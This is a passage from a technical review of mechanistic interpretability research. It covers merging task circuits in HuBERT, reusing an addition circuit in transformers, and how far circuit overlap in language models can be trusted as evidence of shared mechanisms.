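and the scale factor for each circuit is *t* divided by its own density. If the circuits keep 2% and 18% of the weights, the target is 6%. The sparse circuit gets a factor of 3 and the dense one a factor of 1/3. Multiplying density by scale factor now gives 6% for both, so neither should drown out the other. The team limits the factors to between 0.05 and 5. A circuit with 0.5% of the weights, merged with one that has 18%, would therefore get a factor of 5 instead of 6.

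Tripling the weights is a crude correction, since HuBERT's later layers are adapted to the original ones. It also means the merged system is no longer strictly a part of HuBERT.

The GPT-2 results give some reason to doubt that the denser circuit generally dominates a union. The two pronoun circuits hold about 1.4% and 1.6% of the weights, while the noun circuits hold only 0.2% to 0.5%. If the denser circuit dominated, a union of one pronoun circuit and one noun circuit should behave like the pronoun circuit. But in all eight such unions, the pronoun task lost more accuracy than the noun task, and in four of them accuracy on the noun task rose. Density may still matter in HuBERT, where the differences are larger in absolute terms. Wei and colleagues don't report results for rescaling without their second remedy, so it is hard to tell how much rescaling helps.

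### Merging one matrix at a time

The second remedy deals with interference by merging circuits only where merging does little harm. Each HuBERT circuit consists of 193 masks, 144 for arrays of weights and 49 for sets of connections. The algorithm goes through them from input to output. At each one, it gives both circuits the union of their masks and measures how well each circuit still detects its own sound.

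The algorithm measures the effect of each merger with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed sounds. It keeps the union of the two masks if both circuits stay within 0.02 of their scores before the merger, so a detector that started at 0.85 has to stay at 0.83 or above. Otherwise, each circuit keeps its own mask at that point. For pairs of vowels, the algorithm merged about 90% of the masks, and the result was comparable to running the circuits separately.

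When merging more than two circuits, the order matters. Adding 15 vowels one at a time takes 119 evaluations per mask, because each step tests all the earlier vowels again. Merging them into pairs, then fours, then eights takes 59. Wei and colleagues also tried a third order, in which each step merges the two groups that can share the most masks.

| System | Accuracy on 15 vowels | Density |
|---|---|---|
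| Separate circuits | 82.3% | 1.13% |
| Merged one at a time | 77.9% | 1.11% |
| Merged in pairs, then fours, then eights | 81.8% | 1.10% |
| Most compatible groups merged first | 82.2% | 1.10% |
| The whole of HuBERT | 86.4% | 100% |

Merging the circuits in pairs loses half a point, much less than the 4.1 points lost by extracting them. Adding one vowel at a time loses 4.4 points. One possible reason is that the algorithm seems to measure the allowed loss of 0.02 from the start of each merger, so small losses could add up. The first vowel goes through 14 mergers when the others join one by one, but only four when circuits merge in pairs and the groups double in size each time.

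CircuitTree is named after the tree in which it stores the results. At each point where two branches meet, the tree records which masks the circuits below can share. To find the mask for the vowel "ee" in a given matrix, the system starts at the top and moves down towards "ee" until it reaches a successful merger for that matrix. If there is none, it uses the original "ee" mask. This preserves earlier mergers when a later one fails. For example, suppose the circuits for "ee" and "ih" can share a mask for some matrix, but a later merger with "oo" and "ah" fails there. The circuits for "ee" and "ih" still share their mask, while those for "oo" and "ah" use other masks.

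As a result, different sounds can use different versions of the same matrix, but each pass through HuBERT can use only one version. The merged system should therefore still need several passes for each recording. It is closer to a compact store of many detectors than to a single small network that recognises every vowel at once.

### What the detectors share

After merging all 39 circuits, Wei and colleagues report that 99.5% of the circuit components are partly shared and 30.3% are shared by all. Each component is a whole mask, not a single weight, and it counts as partly shared if at least two sounds use the same merged version. Vowels and consonants have separate trees, so "all" presumably means all the sounds in one tree. The percentages match 384 and 117 of the 386 masks in the two trees.

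Two circuits can share a mask in this sense and have almost no weights in common. If one circuit keeps 2,000 of a matrix's 100,000 weights and an unrelated circuit keeps 3,000, about 60 weights will belong to both. The union will have about 4,940 weights. If both detectors still work with the union as their mask, the mask counts as shared, even though only about 1% of its weights belong to both circuits.

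The density figures suggest that something like this happened with the vowels. The paper doesn't explain how it calculates density, and the 1.13% for separate circuits is lower than the 2% to 3% it gives for the sparsest ones, so the two figures must measure different things. A union can only add weights to a circuit's mask, so merging can't reduce the number of weights each detector uses. The fall from 1.13% to 1.10% makes sense if the figure counts all the weights stored for the 15 vowels, with each shared weight counted once. On that reading, merging saved less than 3% of the weights, and the original circuits had little in common.

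Wei and colleagues write that the merged system recovers most of each sound's circuitry "from a common pool". But the merging created much of that pool, so the 99.5% isn't evidence that HuBERT reuses the same parts for different sounds. It may mostly reflect how many extra weights a detector can tolerate. Merging each circuit with random masks of the same density would test this. If those merges stayed within the 0.02 limit about as often, the high rate of sharing would have little to do with speech.

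### From sounds to syllables

To transcribe a syllable, the system uses another DiscoGP circuit, the gate, to determine whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. The two trees then identify the vowel and the consonant, and a fixed template puts them in order. For "ab", the gate should select "vowel first" and the trees should identify "a" and "b".

The merged system gets 64.8% of syllables right, compared with 66.0% when every circuit runs separately. There are 720 possible answers (15 vowels, 24 consonants and two orders), so both scores are far above chance.

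Each of the 39 circuits can only answer yes or no about one sound, so none of them could transcribe a syllable alone, as Wei and colleagues emphasise. The gate and the template turn those answers into a syllable, and the researchers designed that arrangement themselves. The vowel detectors receive the recording but never the consonant detectors' answer. Transcription is therefore a joint task whose parts run in parallel, and the template acts as the "and" that joins them. The fixed comparison of pictures played a similar role in the odd-one-out puzzles.

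The scores fit this description. Separate vowel circuits are right 82.3% of the time. If errors were independent, an overall score of 66.0% would mean that the system gets both the consonant and the order right about 80% of the time. The syllable score would then be the product of the scores for its parts. The designers can predict how well the system will do because they decided how the parts would connect.

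The experiment does not show how HuBERT itself would recognise whole syllables. To find out, researchers could train an output layer to classify syllables directly and search for the circuit it uses. They could then measure how much of this circuit lies inside the union of the vowel and consonant circuits.

### An addition circuit inside a new network

An engineer can put a finished circuit into a larger network and let training connect it, instead of designing the connections. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) tried this with a circuit for addition in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*.

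They began by training small transformers to add numbers and working out how the models do it. The network writes the answer from left to right, so in 555 + 448 = 1003 it has to compute the leading 1 before it writes any other digit. But the carry that produces this 1 starts at the right, with 5 + 8 = 13. The network sorts each pair of digits into one of three classes. A sum of 10 or more produces a carry, a sum of 8 or less doesn't, and a sum of 9 produces one only if a carry arrives from the right. Here the first two pairs add up to 9, so whether they produce carries depends on the last pair.

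The team then checked whether the parts they had identified were enough. In a network for five-digit numbers, they kept 48 of 152 elements, each one attention head or block at one position in the text, and set the rest to their averages. The circuit retained 94% of the network's accuracy, while a random set of the same size retained none. With a harsher ablation, which replaces the activations of the remaining elements with activations from other problems, it retained 62%.

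In the reuse experiment, the researchers copied the weights of an addition network into part of a larger network, then trained the larger network on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. They examined one of the resulting networks for six-digit numbers, which used 96 elements, 48 of them from the addition network.

| Type of problem | Elements used | Inserted elements used |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 of 48 |
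| Subtraction with a positive answer | 70 | 40 of 48 |
| Subtraction with a negative answer | 53 | 29 of 48 |

After training, 39 of the 48 inserted elements helped with more than one type of problem, so training mostly adapted the adder to subtraction instead of building a separate circuit. Quirke and colleagues think this is because each operation takes two digits and outputs one. For the digits 7 and 4, addition gives 1 (with a carry), 7 − 4 gives 3, and 4 − 7 gives 7 (with a borrow). They suspect that a single element outputs all three results at once. Other heads read the plus or minus sign in the problem and the sign of the answer, which allows a later block to select the right result. These heads act like the gate in the speech system, except that the network learned this role in training.

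It is less clear that inserting the circuit made any difference. Networks trained from scratch on both operations also became highly accurate, and many of their elements serve both operations too. One six-digit network trained from scratch made one addition error and no subtraction errors in a million problems of each kind. Three networks of the same size that started with the inserted weights made between zero and four errors. Training may lead networks like these to share elements between addition and subtraction even without an inserted circuit.

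The circuit that the team had verified also changed after insertion, as the network learned subtraction. An engineer might want to reuse a known part because its behaviour is already understood, but this one would need to be analysed again. That second analysis can be harder. In a six-digit network that does both operations, the elements the team had mapped retained 89% of the accuracy on addition, but only about half on subtractions with positive answers and 37% on those with negative answers. The team reports that further analysis closed this gap.

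They also tried to keep the inserted part fixed by copying its original weights back every 100 training steps. They concluded that this constrains the network too much, but their results show a milder effect. When they restored only the attention heads, the network made 3 addition errors and 8 subtraction errors per million. When they restored the blocks as well, it made 17 addition errors and 3,120 subtraction errors per million, which still leaves 99.7% of subtractions correct. That loss of accuracy could be acceptable to someone who needs the adder to stay unchanged. However, they trained only one network of each kind, and both had two more layers than the inserted adder. Those extra layers might have done most of the subtraction without using the adder.

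Each of these problems also requires either addition or subtraction, so none uses the result of one in the other. Training a network to compute (*a* + *b*) − *c* with a fixed adder inside it would come closer to testing a compound task. If training connected the adder's output to a new subtraction circuit, changing the stored sum should change the final answer predictably.

### Starting from shared parts

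Both projects begin with circuits for particular tasks and then try to make them share components. *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead looks for small circuits that already serve many tasks in a language model. Its method, ModCirc, collects these circuits in a "modular circuit vocabulary", with a description of what each one does. In a medical model, for example, the same components identify a patient's symptoms whether the task is diagnosing, recommending treatment or writing a summary.

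The main aim is to save work. If a new task uses circuits already in the vocabulary, researchers can reuse the existing descriptions instead of interpreting every component again. This would help only partly with compound tasks, because a list of circuits leaves out their order and the connections between them.

The reasoning can also be circular. If a method selects circuits because they appear in many tasks, finding them in those same tasks is not evidence that other tasks reuse them. A fairer test would be to build the vocabulary from one set of tasks, then check how much of a new compound task's circuit the vocabulary covers and whether the descriptions still fit.

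## How far overlap between circuits can be trusted as evidence

Overlap between circuits is good evidence only if a search reveals which parts of the network a task uses. If a task has several circuits, the searches for the primitive and compound tasks may pick different ones, making overlap low even when the network reuses the primitive tasks' circuits. If even unrelated tasks share a circuit, overlap will be high whether or not the network builds the compound task's circuit from those of its parts. Two studies from 2026 found both problems in language models.

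### Two circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, returned to the Mary-and-John task, in which GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives something. They used DiscoGP, which keeps a small set of connections and sets the rest to zero, and added a penalty for connections that an earlier circuit already contains:

λ · (1/|*E*|) · Σ σ(*l*ₑ), summed over every connection *e* in the earlier circuit.

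Here |*E*| is the number of connections, and σ(*l*ₑ) is close to 1 if the new search is likely to keep *e* and close to 0 if not. The rest of the loss still rewards correct answers and small circuits. The search therefore replaces an old connection when a substitute works about as well, and keeps it when dropping it would raise the total loss.

The first two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both choose the right name every time. They share 96 of the 2,351 connections in either circuit, an IoU of 4.1%. Two unrelated circuits of these sizes would share only about 46, though Chen and colleagues call the overlap close to chance. On eight other tasks involving grammar and computer code, pairs of circuits with accuracies of at least 91% had IoUs between 5.1% and 11.0%.

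Even without the penalty, two searches with different random seeds gave an IoU of only 18.5% on the Mary-and-John task. The team then ran 20 searches of each kind:

| | Different seeds only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.6% |
| Average connections per circuit | 987 | 929 |
| Connections in all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 |
| Connections in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |

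The 20 circuits vary a great deal, but they draw on a limited part of the network. Unrelated circuits of the same size would use about 14,300 different connections in total, nearly twice as many as these did. Chen and colleagues emphasise how few connections all 20 circuits share, but that number cannot rise as circuits are added, and 20 unrelated circuits would almost certainly share none.

### A small core with most of the accuracy

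The 11 connections common to all 20 penalised circuits score over 90% on their own. IoU counts every connection equally, so two circuits can have an IoU of 4% and still share the few connections that matter most.

The first pair of circuits also suggests a shared core. Removing the first circuit from the network leaves 93% of the second intact, yet the remaining network gets only 46% right, which is about chance. The second circuit therefore isn't a full backup for the first. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the thousands of connections outside both circuits interfere with the second circuit.

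Chen and colleagues reduced the core to three connections that still score 86.7%. These run from the input to the first block of units, then to one attention head near the end of the network, and then to the output. The original 2022 study of the task found that this head lowers the scores of names it attends to. In the three-connection circuit, nothing from the prompt reaches the parts of the head that decide where to attend, so it should attend to all words equally. Because the giver's name appears twice and the recipient's once, the head would lower the giver's score more. If so, the circuit gets the answer by counting names, which is probably not the full network's main method.

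The team also tested whether the core is indispensable. When they barred all three connections from the search, no circuit scored above 80% on the whole task. They found good circuits without the core only after splitting the task by the order of the names, which makes it much easier. In prompts like "Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to", the answer is always the second name mentioned, so a circuit could choose the answer by position alone. The split result is therefore weak evidence that the network can do the original task without these connections.

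How different two circuits look also depends on whether we compare their components or their connections. The first two circuits have an IoU of 64.2% when we compare components. But each contains about 70% of all components, so unrelated circuits of these sizes would have an IoU of about 54%.

### Would the string-edit circuits vary as much?

The five searches for the prepend circuit produced identical masks, but this doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues. Those five searches all started from the same settings, whereas DiscoGP starts from random settings and draws random masks during training.

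Stability also depends on the target of the search. Using a different mask-learning method, Chen and colleagues found that the lowest IoU between two circuits from different random seeds was 0.34 when the circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every word, but 0.06 when they only had to favour the right name. Mondorf and colleagues also match the full model's probabilities, which should make their circuits more stable. However, Chen and colleagues suspect that this target retains connections that support the output in general and have little to do with the task and, if so, some of the extra overlap is not evidence about the task.

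Adding the overlap penalty to the string-edit search would test this directly. If the search found a second faithful repeat circuit that shared few units with the first, each existing overlap between repeat and another operation would be one of many possible values.

### Why many circuits might work

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that each connection adds a little to the scores of the possible answers, and many different sets of connections add up to nearly the same total. Suppose six connections raise the right name's lead by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points, and a lead of 7 is enough. Then the connections worth 1 and 6 points are enough together, as are those worth 2 and 5, and those worth 3 and 4, yet the three pairs have no connections in common. A network with thousands of connections has far more possible sets.

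They prove this by counting. If there are more circuits of a given size than distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must give nearly the same output. If the surplus of circuits is large enough, two such circuits must also have little overlap. When the full model's top answer leads the alternatives by a large margin relative to the remaining error, both circuits choose the same answers as the model.

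The theorem assumes that contributions add up, and its counting condition is hard to meet. The proof treats each attention head and each block as a single connection, which gives GPT-2 small 156 connections and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. A test with 100 prompts and two names per prompt produces 200 scores. Even if each score could take only two distinguishable values, there would be 2²⁰⁰ possible outputs, more than there are circuits. The theorem shows how a task can come to have many circuits, but the evidence that GPT-2 has them comes from the experiments.

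Chen and colleagues hold that the circuits they find are causally relevant, but that each is one of many that can do the task. On this view, a primitive circuit still shows one way the network can reverse a string, and a researcher can still test whether that circuit works inside a compound task.

### Different circuits, same mechanism

Researchers disagree about whether such circuits are different mechanisms or different samples of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue for one mechanism, based on 75 circuits from five language models. The models saw five words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and had to copy the target. Some circuits came from sequences of common words and others from sequences of rare ones.

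In the largest model, the circuits found by two searches had an average IoU of 0.39 when the searches used words of similar frequency and 0.37 when they used words of different frequency. The team then took the connections that appeared in circuits for only one frequency range and added them to a core shared by all the circuits. These connections were mostly not specialised to that range, since they improved accuracy on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own, depending on the model.

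*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares the circuits that 7,561 combinations of published settings produced for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. Mahale also checked whether the circuits got the same examples right, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.015, which Mahale takes as evidence that the circuits are not one mechanism in different forms.

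Many of these circuits barely do the task. A third have only ten connections, and the smallest get about half the answers right. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for large, accurate circuits.

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. In the four larger models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. These circuits were right 88% to 96% of the time on average, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples if their errors were unrelated. So in both studies, different circuits make mistakes on different examples.

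This doesn't settle the dispute, because two incomplete copies of one mechanism can fail on different examples if each search leaves out different backup routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues' test, which moves connections between conditions, is more informative because it measures what the differing parts contribute.

### One circuit for unrelated tasks

Li and Subramani studied the opposite problem using six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the Mary-and-John task, multiple-choice questions about colours and two sets of school science questions. In five models with 2 to 4 billion weights, they scored every attention head and block of units on 1,000 examples per task. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

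Changing the attribution method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. With EAP-IG, the method used for two-step arithmetic, circuits for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. The circuits that EAP-IG and another method, RelP, found for the same task had an IoU of only 0.23.

The simple chance formula treats all components alike, so it can underestimate how much circuits would overlap by chance, partly because whole blocks of units make up a disproportionate share of the circuits. In one of the Llama models, these blocks are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. In the two Gemma models, they make up over 93% of the circuits on average, and the circuits for logic and for the Mary-and-John task are identical. Each Gemma model has only 26 such blocks, so two circuits that each contained 22 of them, picked at random, would have an expected IoU of about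 0.73. The simple formula gives 0.05 for circuits that each contain a tenth of the network.

The removal experiments agree with the overlaps. The last column of the table shows how much more accuracy a task lost when the team ablated its own circuit instead of another task's, both for whole components and for single units inside the blocks:

| Elements | Method | Share of an example's circuit inside the task's circuit (median) | Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit |
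|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single units | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single units | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Building circuits from single units recovers much of the specificity, but a task's circuit then contains only a small part of what the network uses on any one example. For the Mary-and-John task, removing the single-unit circuit didn't reduce accuracy. In one model, the team also built circuits from learned features, which often respond to a single concept. These circuits were about a tenth the size of the single-unit circuits and about as specific, but only slightly more consistent from example to example.

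Whole components aren't always so general. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines attention heads that represent the task a model has to do. On average, 73% of the heads for a task were the same under two styles of prompting, and they were specific to the type of task. That analysis selects heads by their role and leaves out the blocks that make up much of Li and Subramani's circuits.

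Li and Subramani apply their result to the string-edit experiments, among others. They object that Mondorf and colleagues don't establish whether shared elements reflect a shared algorithm or are needed for every task. The objection is fair, but the size of the problem may differ for the string-edit circuits, which are made up of individual units and mostly overlap well above chance. Li and Subramani also didn't test any multi-step tasks, so their result doesn't show how much a compound task's circuit would share with the circuits of its parts beyond the elements every task needs.

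If a block prepares words for every task, the compound task does reuse part of the circuits for the primitive tasks. But a researcher learns little from this overlap about how the network combines reversing and shifting.

### Controls for comparing a compound circuit with its parts

These results suggest that a comparison needs controls, the simplest of which is to replace the primitive circuits with random masks of the same size. These masks should also contain the same kinds of components in the same layers, or a Gemma circuit would look far more specific than it is. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) does this for attention heads shared by two tasks, by comparing the observed overlap with random draws within each layer.

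Circuit size can reverse a comparison with chance, as it did in Mahale's data. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and the layers it mostly uses, then counted how often two statements differed. Across all sizes, discovered circuits differed in 73% of pairs and random ones in 68%, so the search seemed to do worse than chance. Among circuits of equal size, discovered ones differed in 27% of pairs and random ones in 42%. The ranking reversed because large random circuits touch every component and so always produce the same statement.

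Comparison with random masks can't show whether overlap comes from machinery that every task uses. To test for that, researchers need to compare against unions of circuits for unrelated tasks, with the same number of circuits and about the same total size as the union for the compound task's actual parts. The prompts should also have a similar format, since a network may use much of a circuit just to read the prompt. Subtracting the elements that all tasks share isn't enough. When Li and Subramani removed the components found in one task's circuit but not in another's, performance on other tasks usually fell as much as on the task itself. The only exception was addition, where accuracy fell by 95%, compared with an average of 25% on the other tasks.

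Researchers also need several circuits for each task. Repeated searches for the compound task's circuit show how much overlap to expect when the task is the same. Suppose the union of the parts' circuits has an IoU of 0.50 with the compound circuit, while unions of unrelated circuits reach 0.45. If the compound circuits found in repeated searches have an IoU of 0.55 with each other, 0.50 is halfway between the overlap for unrelated circuits and the most one could expect. If they have an IoU of 0.90 with each other, 0.50 is much weaker evidence that the compound circuit is built from the parts' circuits. The two-step arithmetic experiment includes neither comparison.

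The repeated searches should use new examples and different random seeds, and some should use Chen and colleagues' penalty, which finds alternative circuits that chance variation misses. To combine the results, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the connections that most searches select. In their largest model, the connections common to all five word-frequency conditions kept only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, while those common to at least three recovered nearly all of it. Keeping only the connections shared by every circuit can therefore discard interchangeable routes that the network needs. Pooling all the circuits avoids this but increases chance overlap. The 20 penalised circuits for the Mary-and-John task together use 23% of GPT-2's connections, so about 23% of a random circuit's connections would fall in the pool by chance.

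Overlap also needs to be paired with a functional test, because counting shared heads alone can understate what tasks have in common. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports that searches found different attention heads for different relations between words, but the circuits shared a component whose effect carried over from one kind of relation to another.

For a compound task, researchers could adapt the test that Bayat Makou and colleagues used on frequency ranges. They would take the units of the compound circuit that are in none of the primitive circuits, add them to each primitive circuit, and measure the effect on that circuit's task. Units that improve performance on the primitive tasks are probably substitutes for units the earlier searches happened to select, while units that improve only the compound task are better candidates for connecting the parts.

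A test of a circuit should keep only the connections in that circuit. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component the circuit includes. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' largest model, keeping these extra connections raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points. A union of primitive circuits tested this way could pass because of connections that none of those circuits contain.

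Finally, before we trust a method's finding that two circuits don't differ, we should check that the method can detect a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one signal and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for the two rules, and their method detected the difference. A similar test for string edits could use two networks with known designs, one that reverses and then shifts in separate steps and another that computes the combined result directly. If a measure of overlap can't distinguish these two, it would not be informative about a trained network.
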